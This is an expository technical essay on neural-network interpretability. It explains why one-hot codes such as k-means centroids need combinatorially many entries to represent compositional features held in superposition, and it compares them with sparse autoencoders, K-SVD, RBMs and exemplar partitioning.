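# Why one-hot codes cannot represent compositional features held in superposition

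## Features, superposition and one-hot codes

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an *activation*. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer produces one activation per token. An activation is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the length of the list. The network's design fixes d, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to several thousand in large ones. The raw numbers are meaningless to a human reader, so finding out what information an activation contains about a token requires describing it in terms people can understand.

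One way to describe a network's activations is to build a dictionary of typical activations and assign each new activation to the single entry it most resembles. The result is a *one-hot code*, a list of K numbers, one per dictionary entry, in which exactly one number is 1 and the rest are 0. *K-means clustering*, a standard method for grouping data, produces such codes. Another way is to write each activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries, which gives a *sparse sum code*. An old objection to one-hot codes is that if an activation records several things that vary independently, the code needs a separate entry for every combination of them, and there are far more combinations than things. Whether this objection applies to real networks depends on what their activations are made of.

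### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers use *feature* to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or the token belonging to a line of code. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, but they assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The usual illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen". This arithmetic makes sense if gender and royalty are separate directions, because swapping "man" for "woman" then changes only the gender.

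If several features are present, their directions add up. With F features in all, the model is

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i d_i$$

Here x is the activation, $d_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i (d without a subscript is still the number of dimensions), and $a_i$ is the strength of feature i, or zero if the feature is absent. For any one activation, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero, and s is the number that are not. Some versions add a constant vector to the sum, which only moves the origin.

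The model is linear only in how features combine in the activation. Whether a text is in French, for example, is a complicated, nonlinear function of its letters. The claim is that once the network has computed this, it adds the result to the activation.

The formula does not limit F to d. A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap a little. This is called *superposition*, and it causes interference between features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If two neighbouring features, 1 and 2, are both on at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the direction of feature 1 gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The projections for the three absent features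 are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, so replacing negative values with zero removes them. If all five features are on at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were on. Superposition works only when features are rare.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They generated inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a tiny network to compress these inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and reconstruct them, with a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. Given five features that were nearly always on and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two and let them overlap.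 Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

The *linear superposition hypothesis* is the claim that real activations are approximately sparse weighted sums of feature directions that outnumber the dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes almost the same assumption, that every activation is close to a nonnegative combination of at most k of n feature vectors, where n is much larger than the dimension d. It also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

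How a network constructs an activation is a separate matter from how easily a later layer can read a feature back out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the two as representation and accessibility, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reserves the term "linear superposition" for features that a linear decoder can recover almost exactly. Single neurons also commonly respond to several unrelated things, but this alone does not establish superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions is enough to produce such neurons, even though the directions stay perpendicular.

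### Coloured shapes

The linear superposition hypothesis combines superposition with *composition*, which means that several features are present in the same activation and vary independently. The two properties can occur separately, and Olah's (2023) informal note *Distributed Representations* distinguishes them using examples that Thorpe (1989) devised for neuroscience. A layer of on-off units might, for example, have to represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects.

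A *local code* gives every pair of colour and shape its own unit, sixteen in all, and turns on one unit per object. This takes many units but is very flexible. The layer can represent a red circle and a blue square together by turning on both units. A unit in the next layer can use a weighted sum to select any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The code can also mislead researchers, because a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to detect a property) will detect "red" perfectly even though no part of the code stands for red. The probe adds up the units for red circles, red squares and so on.

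A *compositional code* has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in total. Each object turns on two units, and a pairing that is new to the network needs no extra unit. However, this code lacks two abilities of the local code. First, it cannot always show which colour belongs to which shape when several objects are present. If red, blue, circle and square are all on, the scene could be a red circle with a blue square or a blue circle with a red square. Second, no weighted sum of the units can select just the black circles and white triangles. A black circle and a white triangle together use the units black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the unwanted black triangle and white circle. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so both wanted objects cannot score above a threshold while both unwanted ones score below it.

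A *dense code* represents the sixteen objects with only four units by numbering them in binary. It could represent sixteen unrelated things just as well. But a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes, and there is generally no way to represent something in between, like Olah's purple square with rounded corners. The layer also can't represent two objects at once, because all sixteen on-off patterns are already taken. Overlaying two patterns always gives the pattern of a single object, either one of the original two or a third.

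Olah objects to ordering these codes from local to distributed, because the features of the dense code are whole colour-shape pairs, as in the local code. The dense code therefore has superposition without composition, and the eight-unit code has the reverse. Thorpe also described a mixed case in which, for instance, units A and B together mean green while D and E together mean square. This is the closest of his codes to how language models represent features under the linear superposition hypothesis. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space, so a code can have both only if few features are active at once.

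For a single object, the local code is a one-hot code. The question is what happens when we use such a code to describe activations that a network has built compositionally.

### K-means

K-means starts from a collection of N activations and a number K of dictionary entries that the analyst picks in advance. The entries are the *centroids*, and together they form the *codebook*. The algorithm begins with K points as provisional centroids, often K activations drawn at random. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, which divides the space into K *regions*. It then moves each centroid to the average of the activations in its region. The move changes which centroid is nearest to some activations, so the algorithm assigns them all again, averages again, and repeats until nothing changes. What it is driving down is the *distortion*, the mean squared distance between activations and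 their centroids:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - c_{j(n)} \rVert^2$$

where $c_{j(n)}$ is the centroid of the region that contains activation $x_n$. Neither step can raise D. Assigning an activation to its nearest centroid obviously cannot increase its distance, and the average of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the group's members. Since D cannot fall below zero either, the process settles down, though Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, note that it is sure to reach only a local minimum. A different start may end in a better codebook.

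Researchers usually report the result as *variance explained*, which is one minus D divided by the total variance of the activations around their mean. It is zero when K = 1, because the only centroid is the mean, and 100% when there are as many centroids as distinct activations.

K-means can be seen as a kind of dictionary learning in which the centroids are the columns of a matrix C. Each activation is approximated as $x \approx Cz$, where z is a list of K coefficients. A sparse sum code allows z to have a few nonzero entries of any size, while k-means allows only one, which must equal 1. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes the output of k-means as a one-hot code that identifies the best-fitting centroid. In the sparse coding literature, L0 is the number of dictionary entries used for one activation, so k-means is the case L0 = 1 with the coefficient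 fixed at 1.

Clustering has long been described as an extreme sparse representation. Aharon and colleagues call it that, and *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) uses nearly the same terms. Aharon and colleagues built their algorithm, K-SVD, by relaxing k-means. K-SVD alternates between the same two steps as k-means, but it may use several dictionary entries per data point, with coefficients that can take any value. If K-SVD is restricted to a single entry with coefficient 1, its update rule becomes taking the average, and the algorithm reduces to k-means.

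*Gain-shape vector quantization* lifts only one of the two restrictions. It keeps L0 = 1 but lets the coefficient vary, so the code records one entry and a magnitude. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) uses a version in which all entries have length one. The algorithm picks the entry whose dot product with the data point is largest in absolute value, and keeps that dot product as the coefficient. Each entry then covers a whole line through the origin, whereas a k-means centroid covers only the neighbourhood of a point. This helps when an activation contains a single feature at varying strength, because one entry replaces the string of centroids that k-means needs along the line. It helps little when an activation contains two features, because the direction of their sum changes with their relative strengths.

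Coates and Ng also have evidence that L0 = 1 lowers accuracy because the code can use only one entry at a time, not because the dictionary is worse. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 entries from small image patches, encoded images with them, and trained a classifier on the codes. The gain-shape dictionary with its own one-entry code gave 71.4% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set, compared with 77.9% for sparse coding with its own dictionary. When they kept the gain-shape dictionary but switched to a sparse code with several entries, accuracy rose to 78.7%. These scores measure image classification, so they are not direct evidence of how well either code reconstructs a language model's activations.

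### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known sparse sum code for language models comes from the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses an encoder that computes a coefficient for every dictionary entry, $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)_i$, where $W_e$ is a learned weight matrix and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions $d_i$ together to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The number of entries in use varies from one activation to the next, whereas k-means always uses exactly one. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer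 of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, training on 8 billion activations with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

K-SVD, a direct descendant of k-means, can also produce such a code. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to older methods partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets, but researchers at the Stanford AI Lab have since revived K-SVD for language models. They estimate that a naive implementation would need more than 30 days to produce a usable dictionary, while theirs takes 8 minutes. With both methods allowed to use several entries at a time, K-SVD was competitive with SAEs on all six metrics of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for these dictionaries.

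A network built with one-hot activations needs no separate choice of code. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks, which cannot have superposition, and found that the neurons still responded to mixtures of unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. Since these features never occur together, the problem comes purely from having fewer units than things to distinguish, and composition multiplies the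 number of things to distinguish.

### The argument

With these definitions the case against one-hot codes is short:

1. A one-hot code gives each activation exactly one dictionary entry.
2. An activation contains several features at once.
3. Those features combine freely, so that the presence of one gives little information about which others are present.
4. Therefore a one-hot code with low distortion needs about one entry for every combination of features.

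Bengio and colleagues make the classical version of the argument by counting parameters. A clustering method needs a separate set of parameters for each region it distinguishes. A sparse code reuses the same parameters in many regions, and the number of regions it can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of entries in use.

A one-hot code uses one entry by definition, and the step to the conclusion is mathematical, which requires exact meanings for "low" and "about". The claims about activations are empirical and could be false. The linear superposition hypothesis supports only one of them, that activations are sums of several features. It leaves open whether the features combine freely. Suppose a network had thousands of features that only appeared in a few hundred fixed bundles, always at the same strengths. Every activation would still be a sparse sum, but a few hundred centroids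 would describe them all.

The argument does not assume superposition. Even if the four colours and four shapes have eight perpendicular directions in eight dimensions, k-means needs sixteen centroids to reproduce the sixteen objects exactly. Superposition does make the sparse sum harder to find. When directions outnumber dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same activation, and only the requirement that few coefficients be nonzero can single out the right set.

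## Why a one-hot code needs one centroid per combination

Four colours and four shapes give eight directions and sixteen objects, so k-means needs only twice as many centroids as there are directions. The gap widens quickly with more attributes. For G independent attributes with m values each, a sparse sum code needs one direction per value, or Gm in all. A one-hot code that reproduces every object exactly needs a centroid for each of the $m^G$ objects. Ten attributes with four values each require 40 directions, or $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 centroids. An eleventh attribute adds four directions but quadruples the number of centroids, because each object then comes in four versions.

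The linear superposition hypothesis does not sort features into attributes. It only limits how many are active at once. If any s of the F features can be active together, and an active feature always has the same strength, the number of possible activations is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{F}{s} = \frac{F!}{s!\,(F-s)!}$$

For F = 16,384 and s = 50, a one-hot code needs about $10^{146}$ centroids, while the sparse sum code needs only 16,384 directions. This value of F is within the range of dictionary sizes that Bricken and colleagues trained.

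Most of the growth in the number of combinations comes from s, the number of active features. With one active feature there are 16,384 possible activations, so a one-hot code needs no more entries than a sparse sum code. With two there are 134,209,536. Near s = 50, each further active feature multiplies the count by about 320. Numbering all $10^{146}$ combinations takes only 486 bits, and a plain list of the 50 active features takes 700, but a one-hot code needs a separate entry for every combination.

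Rules about which features can occur together reduce the number of possible combinations. The ten attributes above have 40 values between them, and there are 847,660,528 ways to choose ten values out of 40. Requiring exactly one value per attribute eliminates more than 99.8% of these and leaves 1,048,576, but the number left still grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Stronger dependence between features could leave few enough combinations for a codebook to give each one its own centroid.

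### Allowing for error

K-means is meant to approximate activations, so the centroid count should allow some error. The calculation is simplest if the F directions are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length one) and every active feature has strength 1. Each activation is then a sum of s directions, and its squared length is s.

If two activations share t of their s active features, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared features and leaves 2(s − t) directions, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 2(s − t). Replacing one active feature with another therefore moves an activation by a squared distance of 2, whatever the other features are.

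Now require every activation to be within squared distance εs of its centroid, where ε is the fraction of the squared length that the code is allowed to lose. The number of centroids this takes has a lower bound, which follows in four steps:

1. Two activations in the same region are each within √(εs) of the centroid, so they are at most 2√(εs) apart. Their squared distance is at most 4εs.
2. That squared distance is also 2(s − t), so s − t ≤ 2εs. One activation turns into the other by swapping at most 2εs features.
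3. The number of combinations exactly j swaps away from a given one is $\binom{s}{j}\binom{F-s}{j}$, because there are $\binom{s}{j}$ ways to choose the features to remove and $\binom{F-s}{j}$ ways to choose their replacements.
4. A region therefore contains at most the sum of these numbers for j from 0 to 2εs, and the regions together have to contain all the combinations.

The result is

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\binom{F}{s}}{\sum_{j \le 2\varepsilon s} \binom{s}{j}\binom{F-s}{j}}$$

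As an example, let F = 100, s = 5 and ε = 0.1. There are 75,287,520 combinations. The tolerance is a squared distance of 0.5, and 2εs = 1, so activations in the same region can differ by at most one swap. A region therefore contains at most 1 + 5 × 95 = 476 combinations. The code needs at least 158,168 centroids to stay within the tolerance, while 100 directions represent every combination without error.

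The triangle inequality in the first step is loose, so the real requirement is much higher. Suppose a region contained three activations. Each pair would be one swap apart, so the three would form an equilateral triangle with a squared side length of 2. The best position for a shared centroid is the centre of the triangle, but its squared distance from each corner is 2/3, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.5. No region can therefore contain more than two activations, and the code needs at least 37,643,760 centroids. With any tolerance below 0.5, no two activations could share a centroid, and the code would need all 75 million. The general formula is still useful because it applies to any F, s and ε up to one half. When ε reaches one half, the sum in the denominator includes every combination and the bound falls to a single centroid.

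| | F = 100, s = 5 | F = 16,384, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 100 | 16,384 |
| Combinations | 75,287,520 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁶ |
| Fewest centroids by the formula, ε = 0.1 | 158,168 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Fewest centroids by the formula, ε = 0.25 | 1,669 | 9 × 10⁵¹ |

In the larger example, tolerating 10% error reduces the bound by a factor of more than $10^{45}$, but the bound is still far larger than any codebook.

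The same ratio appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. In *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1*, Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010) prove that there are at least $(F/4s)^{s/2}$ combinations of s features such that any two have fewer than half their features in common. They pick one combination, discard all those that share at least half their features with it, pick another from the rest, and continue until none are left. The number discarded at each pick is at most the sum in the denominator above with ε = ¼. The squared distance between any two chosen combinations is more than s, so no centroid can be within a squared distance of s/4 of both, and each combination needs its own centroid. This bound is weaker, about 7 × 10⁴⁷ for the larger example, but its formula is simpler and clearly shows the exponential growth in s. *Entropy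 numbers of finite-dimensional embeddings* (2018) describes the lemma as very well known in coding theory.

These are all worst-case bounds, because they require every activation to be within the tolerance. K-means minimises the average squared distance, so it can leave some activations far from any centroid. If all combinations are equally likely, representing only a tenth of them within the tolerance takes at least a tenth as many centroids as the formula gives, or about 15,800 in the smaller example. If some combinations are much more common than others, k-means can place its centroids near the common ones. Working out how far the average error falls with a given number of centroids requires a separate calculation.

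The assumption that all strengths equal 1 favours the one-hot code. If strengths vary, the activations with a given set of active features spread over an s-dimensional region, and a single point cannot represent them all. Replacing each centroid with a subspace would let one dictionary entry cover a combination at every strength, but there would still be $\binom{F}{s}$ subspaces. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes the sparse dictionary model as a mixture of a very large number of subspaces. These subspaces are not independent, because they all draw on the same set of directions. A sparse sum code makes use of this shared structure, unlike a code that treats each subspace as a separate cluster.

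### Orthogonal and overlapping directions

The derivation used orthonormal directions, so there was no superposition in it at all. The exponential count came entirely from composition.

Superposition alone does not prevent k-means from representing features exactly. Suppose a network packs 1,000 features into 100 dimensions, but only one is ever active at a time and always at the same strength. Then there are only 1,000 possible activations, which 1,000 centroids reproduce exactly. A sparse sum code also needs 1,000 directions. Olah makes a related comparison for codes made of on-off units, where m bits can store only m features that combine freely, but exponentially many that never combine.

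Adding superposition to composition changes the distances between combinations but not the list of combinations. The pentagon from the previous section is an extreme case. Features 1 and 3 sum to a vector of length 0.618 in the direction of feature 2. The squared distance between "1 and 3" and "2 alone" is therefore about 0.15, whereas it would be 3 if the directions were orthogonal. One centroid could cover both with little error, but only because the activation has nearly lost the difference between them. A later layer of the network would also have difficulty telling them apart.

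A network that uses superposition well must avoid such near-collisions, at least among combinations that occur. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states this requirement in terms of distances. The difference between two vectors with s nonzero entries each has up to 2s nonzero entries, so compressing such vectors into fewer dimensions approximately preserves the distances between them if it approximately preserves the length of every vector with up to 2s nonzero entries. The *restricted isometry constant* δ measures the error in this approximation. Here, it is the smallest number for which the squared length of any weighted sum of up to 2s directions is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times what it would be if the directions were orthonormal.

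When the directions overlap, the squared distance between two activations is at least 2(s − t)(1 − δ), so activations in the same region can differ by up to 2εs/(1 − δ) swaps instead of 2εs. In the example with 100 features, this limit was one swap. The number of swaps must be whole, and the limit does not reach two until δ is ½, so the covering bound of 158,168 centroids is unchanged for any smaller δ.

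*Mathematics of Data Science* estimates that a network with randomly chosen directions needs roughly 2s log(F/2s) dimensions to keep δ small. With F = 16,384 and s = 50, this is about 500 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, compared with 16,384 for orthogonal directions. The number of combinations determines this figure too. Foucart and colleagues use their well-separated combinations to derive a minimum number of dimensions for recovering sparse vectors. Each combination needs its own ball of space, and the volume available for balls grows exponentially with the dimension, so the number of dimensions only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of combinations. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives a similar limit from a similar packing argument. A one-hot code needs a separate codebook entry for every ball, so its codebook grows in proportion to the number of combinations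 rather than its logarithm.

### Combinations missing from the data

The number of sampled activations limits how many centroids an analyst can learn, even with unlimited memory. Each centroid is an average of sampled activations, so a sample of N activations supports at most N centroids, and a combination that never appears in the sample cannot have its own centroid.

In the example with 100 features, a sample of 75 million activations has one activation per combination on average. If the combinations are equally likely, about 37% of them will be missing from that sample, and it takes about 1.4 billion activations on average to see them all. By contrast, each feature is active in one activation in twenty, so 200 activations will almost certainly include every feature at least once. Estimating the feature directions takes more than 200 activations, but every activation that contains a feature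 provides evidence about its direction, whichever other features are present.

The difference is larger with F = 16,384 and s = 50. In a sample of 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues used, each feature would be active about 24 million times. If all combinations were equally likely, the chance that any combination occurred twice would be less than 1 in $10^{126}$.

An analyst could make each of the 8 billion activations its own centroid, which would reduce the distortion on the sample to zero. But a new activation would typically share only six or seven of its 50 features with the closest centroid. With orthonormal directions and unit strengths, the squared distance between them would be 88 or 86. The mean of all activations is at a squared distance of just under 50 from any activation, so on new data the 8 billion centroids would do worse than a single centroid at the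 mean. Averaging many activations per centroid avoids this, but the centroids then no longer represent individual combinations.

Bengio and colleagues trace this problem to the assumption that nearby inputs behave alike. Methods that generalise from this assumption alone need examples of each variation in the data, and the number of variations may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. Real activations are surely less random than this example, and a sample contains many near-repeats if the same features keep occurring together. The limit becomes more severe as more of the combinations are new.

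### Clusters and distributed representations

The parameter count that Bengio and colleagues made in 2012 also applies to Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which they put in the same class as k-means. For sparse codes, they estimated that k nonzero entries can distinguish up to about $2^k$ regions. That estimate is conservative because it counts only the ways of switching k given entries on and off. If any k of the code's N entries can be nonzero, there are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose them.

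A decision tree also needs a separate leaf for each region, even though the path from its root to a leaf passes through several questions, much like a list of features. Bengio and colleagues point out that the number of regions grows only linearly with the number of parameters. They also find that soft clustering, in which a data point can belong partly to several clusters, is only slightly better than hard clustering.

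This version of the argument concerns how many things a code can distinguish, whether or not the data contain that many. It also leaves out distortion, so the covering bound is the more useful form for k-means.

Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, proved a precise version for soft clustering. They compared two models of the probability distribution of n binary variables. The first, a *mixture of products*, has one hidden variable with k possible values. Each value selects a component, within which the n variables are independent. This is a probabilistic analogue of a one-hot code because every observation comes from exactly one component, although the model may assign probability to several.

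The other model, the *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM), has m hidden on-off units that can be on in any combination. Given the hidden units, the n variables are again independent, and the log-odds of each variable are a constant plus the sum of its weights from the hidden units that are on. Each hidden unit therefore behaves like a feature whose direction is the unit's weight vector, and the model adds up the directions of the features that are present.

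An RBM is a mixture of products, with one component for each of the $2^m$ patterns of hidden units. It has far fewer parameters than an ordinary mixture of that size because all the components share the same weights. Montúfar and Morton showed that when m is at most three quarters of n, no mixture with fewer than $2^m$ components can represent every distribution the RBM can. For larger m, the mixture needs at least $2^{3n/4}$ components. With n = 40 visible units and m = 30 hidden units, the RBM has 1,270 parameters, while the mixture needs 1,073,741,824 components and about 44 billion parameters.

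The proof uses the idea of a *strong mode*, a string of n bits that is more probable than all its neighbours (the strings that differ from it in one bit) combined. A distribution has at most one strong mode when its variables are independent, because any string that is not the most probable has a more probable neighbour. If a string is not a strong mode of any component in a mixture of such distributions, its neighbours are together at least as probable as it is in every component, and hence in the mixture. A mixture of k components therefore has at most k strong modes.

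Montúfar and Morton built an RBM with $2^m$ strong modes from blocks of three hidden units and four visible variables. Each block gives equal probability to the eight four-bit strings with an even number of ones. Any two of these strings differ in at least two bits, so all eight are strong modes. The blocks are independent, so their mode counts multiply, and ten blocks with 30 hidden units in total have $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ strong modes.

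A mixture component is more flexible than a k-means centroid because it can cover a spread of strings, but the number of components needed can still grow exponentially. The theorem shows only that some RBM distributions need $2^m$ components, and its proof uses one designed to have as many separate peaks as possible. A small mixture may match other RBM distributions well.

An RBM is also limited when it has more hidden units than input dimensions. Montúfar and Morton count the regions of input space in which different patterns of hidden units are most likely. In d dimensions, m hidden units can create at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ such regions. Ten units in a plane can therefore create at most 56 regions, although they have 1,024 on-off patterns. If there are at least as many dimensions as hidden units, all $2^m$ patterns can have a region. A mixture with k components creates at most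 k regions in any number of dimensions.

The RBM does not always have the advantage. A mixture with m + 1 components has the same number of parameters as an RBM with m hidden units. Montúfar and Morton show that when m is at least 3 and at most half of n, the RBM cannot represent some mixtures of this size.

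## What a centroid keeps when the codebook is too small

If a language model represents thousands of features that combine freely, no codebook can have an entry for every combination, so most regions must contain activations with different features. K-means still produces a centroid for every region, and people who read a region's members can often tell what those members have in common. Because a centroid is an average, we can work out exactly what information it keeps about the features its members do not share.

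### The average of a sum

Let R be a region, and let E[a_i | R] be the average strength of feature i over the activations in R, counting zero wherever the feature is absent. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the centroid of R is

$$c_R = \sum_i E[a_i \mid R]\, d_i$$

A centroid is therefore also a weighted sum of feature directions, usually with many more nonzero weights than any single activation has. A feature that every member has at strength 2 gets weight 2. If only half the members have it, it gets weight 1.

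Some features have no influence on which region an activation falls into. For such a feature, E[a_i | R] is the same in every region, so every centroid contains the same multiple of d_i. Subtracting one centroid from another cancels that multiple, and an activation's region gives no information about whether the feature is present.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of a colour word. Its activation contains a heavily weighted feature for the colour, a lighter one for the language of the sentence, and a still lighter one for the word's grammatical role. To put numbers on this, suppose there are four colours at strength 3, two languages (French and English) at strength 2, and two roles (noun and adjective) at strength 1. The eight directions are orthonormal and the sixteen combinations are equally common. With four centroids, the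 best k-means can do is one per colour, and the centroid for red is

$$3\,d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{French}} + d_{\text{English}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\text{noun}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\text{adjective}}$$

No real activation looks like this, because no word in the example is half French and half English. The centroid for blue has the same last four terms, so the two centroids differ only by 3(d_red − d_blue).

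| Centroids | Regions | Distortion | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all colour words together | 9.25 | 0% |
| 4 | one per colour | 2.5 | 73% |
| 8 | one per colour and language | 0.5 | 95% |
| 16 | one per colour, language and role | 0 | 100% |

A sparse sum code with eight directions has no error, whereas eight centroids still miss the grammatical role, and none represents French alone. Four of the centroids contain French, each combined with a different colour. Averaging these four and subtracting the average of the four English centroids gives 2(d_French − d_English), so an analyst can recover the language direction from the codebook, but only if they already know which centroids to group.

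### Which features decide the region

In the example, k-means separates the colours first because they account for most of the variance. When the directions are orthonormal, the total variance is the sum of the variances of the features. An on-off feature with strength w that is present in a fraction p of activations contributes w²p(1 − p). This contribution grows with the square of the strength, so k-means usually separates strong features first.

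Frequency matters too. A feature with strength 3 that occurs in one activation in a thousand contributes a variance of 0.009, while a feature with strength 1 that occurs in half of them contributes 0.25, about 28 times as much. K-means therefore gains more from separating the weaker, more common feature. For k-means, at least, the "heaviest" features are the ones that contribute the most variance.

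The same preference appears in a general result about k-means. *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (Ding and He) proves that if cluster membership could take continuous values instead of yes or no, the best solution would be the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The paper also derives a lower bound on the distortion. K centroids span a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions, so they can account for no more variance than the first K − 1 principal components. In the colour example, three directions account for at most 6.75 of the total variance of 9.25, so the distortion with four centroids is at least 2.5. Using one centroid per colour achieves this minimum.

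A codebook separates heavier features before lighter ones. Suppose ten heavier on-off features vary independently. Separating them cleanly takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, and separating an eleventh, lighter feature as well takes 2,048. The lighter feature has no influence on the smaller codebook, and in the larger one it is present in 1,024 entries rather than having a single entry of its own.

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues found this kind of ordering in a real network, the language model BERT (*Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, 2024). They gave it sentences with known grammatical properties and estimated how much each property contributes to the distance between two sentence representations. For short sentences, clause type ("He smiles" or "Who smiles?") contributed most, followed by subject type ("He" or "The boy"),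 tense and person, in that order. Another 25 copies of BERT trained from different random seeds had the same order.

For sentences with relative clauses, the representations in layer 7 formed nested clusters. The largest clusters separated singular subjects from plural ones. Each of these split in two by whether the relative clause attached to the subject or the object, and then again by verb. A growing codebook would presumably split such data in the same order.

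The network can have separate features even when its clusters are nested. Using the short sentences, Jalouzot and colleagues found groups of neurons in layer 5 that each specialised in a single grammatical property.

### Combinations absent from the sample

A codebook also has to assign a code to activations whose combination of features never occurred in the data it came from. Suppose the sample in the colour example contained no French sentences with the word for red, and k-means produced one centroid for every other pair of colour and language. A French red noun is at a squared distance of 8.5 from the centroid for English red and 18.5 from the centroid for French blue. K-means therefore gives it the same code as an English red noun, and anything that infers the language from that code will get it wrong.

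A sparse sum code could represent the new combination, red in French, exactly, because the sample contained red in English and other colours in French. This works on the assumption that most of what a method learns about one factor carries over to many configurations of the others, which Bengio and colleagues list among their general priors for representation learning. An analyst can get evidence about French from the centroid for English red only by comparing it with other centroids.

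Ordinary members of the English red region are at a squared distance of 0.5 from the centroid, so a squared distance of 8.5 gives some warning that the input is unfamiliar. But the distance is a single number, so it can't show that the language was the unfamiliar part.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's colour word comes from a discussion of the limits of *Exemplar Partitioning*, a clustering method that she applied mainly to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The method subtracts a fixed centre from each activation and scales the result to length one, so that only its direction matters. It then goes through the activations once, in order. An activation within a set distance of an existing *exemplar* joins that exemplar's region, and any other activation becomes the exemplar of a new region. Construction stops when a whole batch, normally 16,384 activations, produces no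 new exemplars.

The analyst chooses the distance threshold instead of K, and a lower threshold gives more regions. Once the dictionary is complete, every activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away. The result is therefore a one-hot code, as with k-means.

The main difference from k-means is that exemplars are real activations and never move. Rumbelow tried to avoid running averages because they attract different activations as they shift. In her tests, this shifting often produced enormous regions that absorbed most of the data while their averages drifted towards the overall mean. This fits the centroid formula, in which each feature's weight gets closer to its average over all the data as a region's members become more varied. She stores each region's mean for later use, and the formula applies to those means if the strengths are rescaled along with the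 activations.

Frequency matters less than in k-means because a new exemplar depends only on distance. A rare activation that is far from everything else gets its own region, even if it contributes almost nothing to the total variance. Light features are still at a disadvantage because they hardly change the distance.

Rumbelow states the limit plainly: the dictionary grows multiplicatively with each finer division, and it never recovers colour, language and role as separate features.

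She tested this on prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which contain a number, a background colour in brackets and a final colour. Red, blue and yellow gave six ordered pairs of different colours, with 50 prompts for each. She clustered the activations at the last token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. She then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions with two groupings of the prompts. The index is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

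| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

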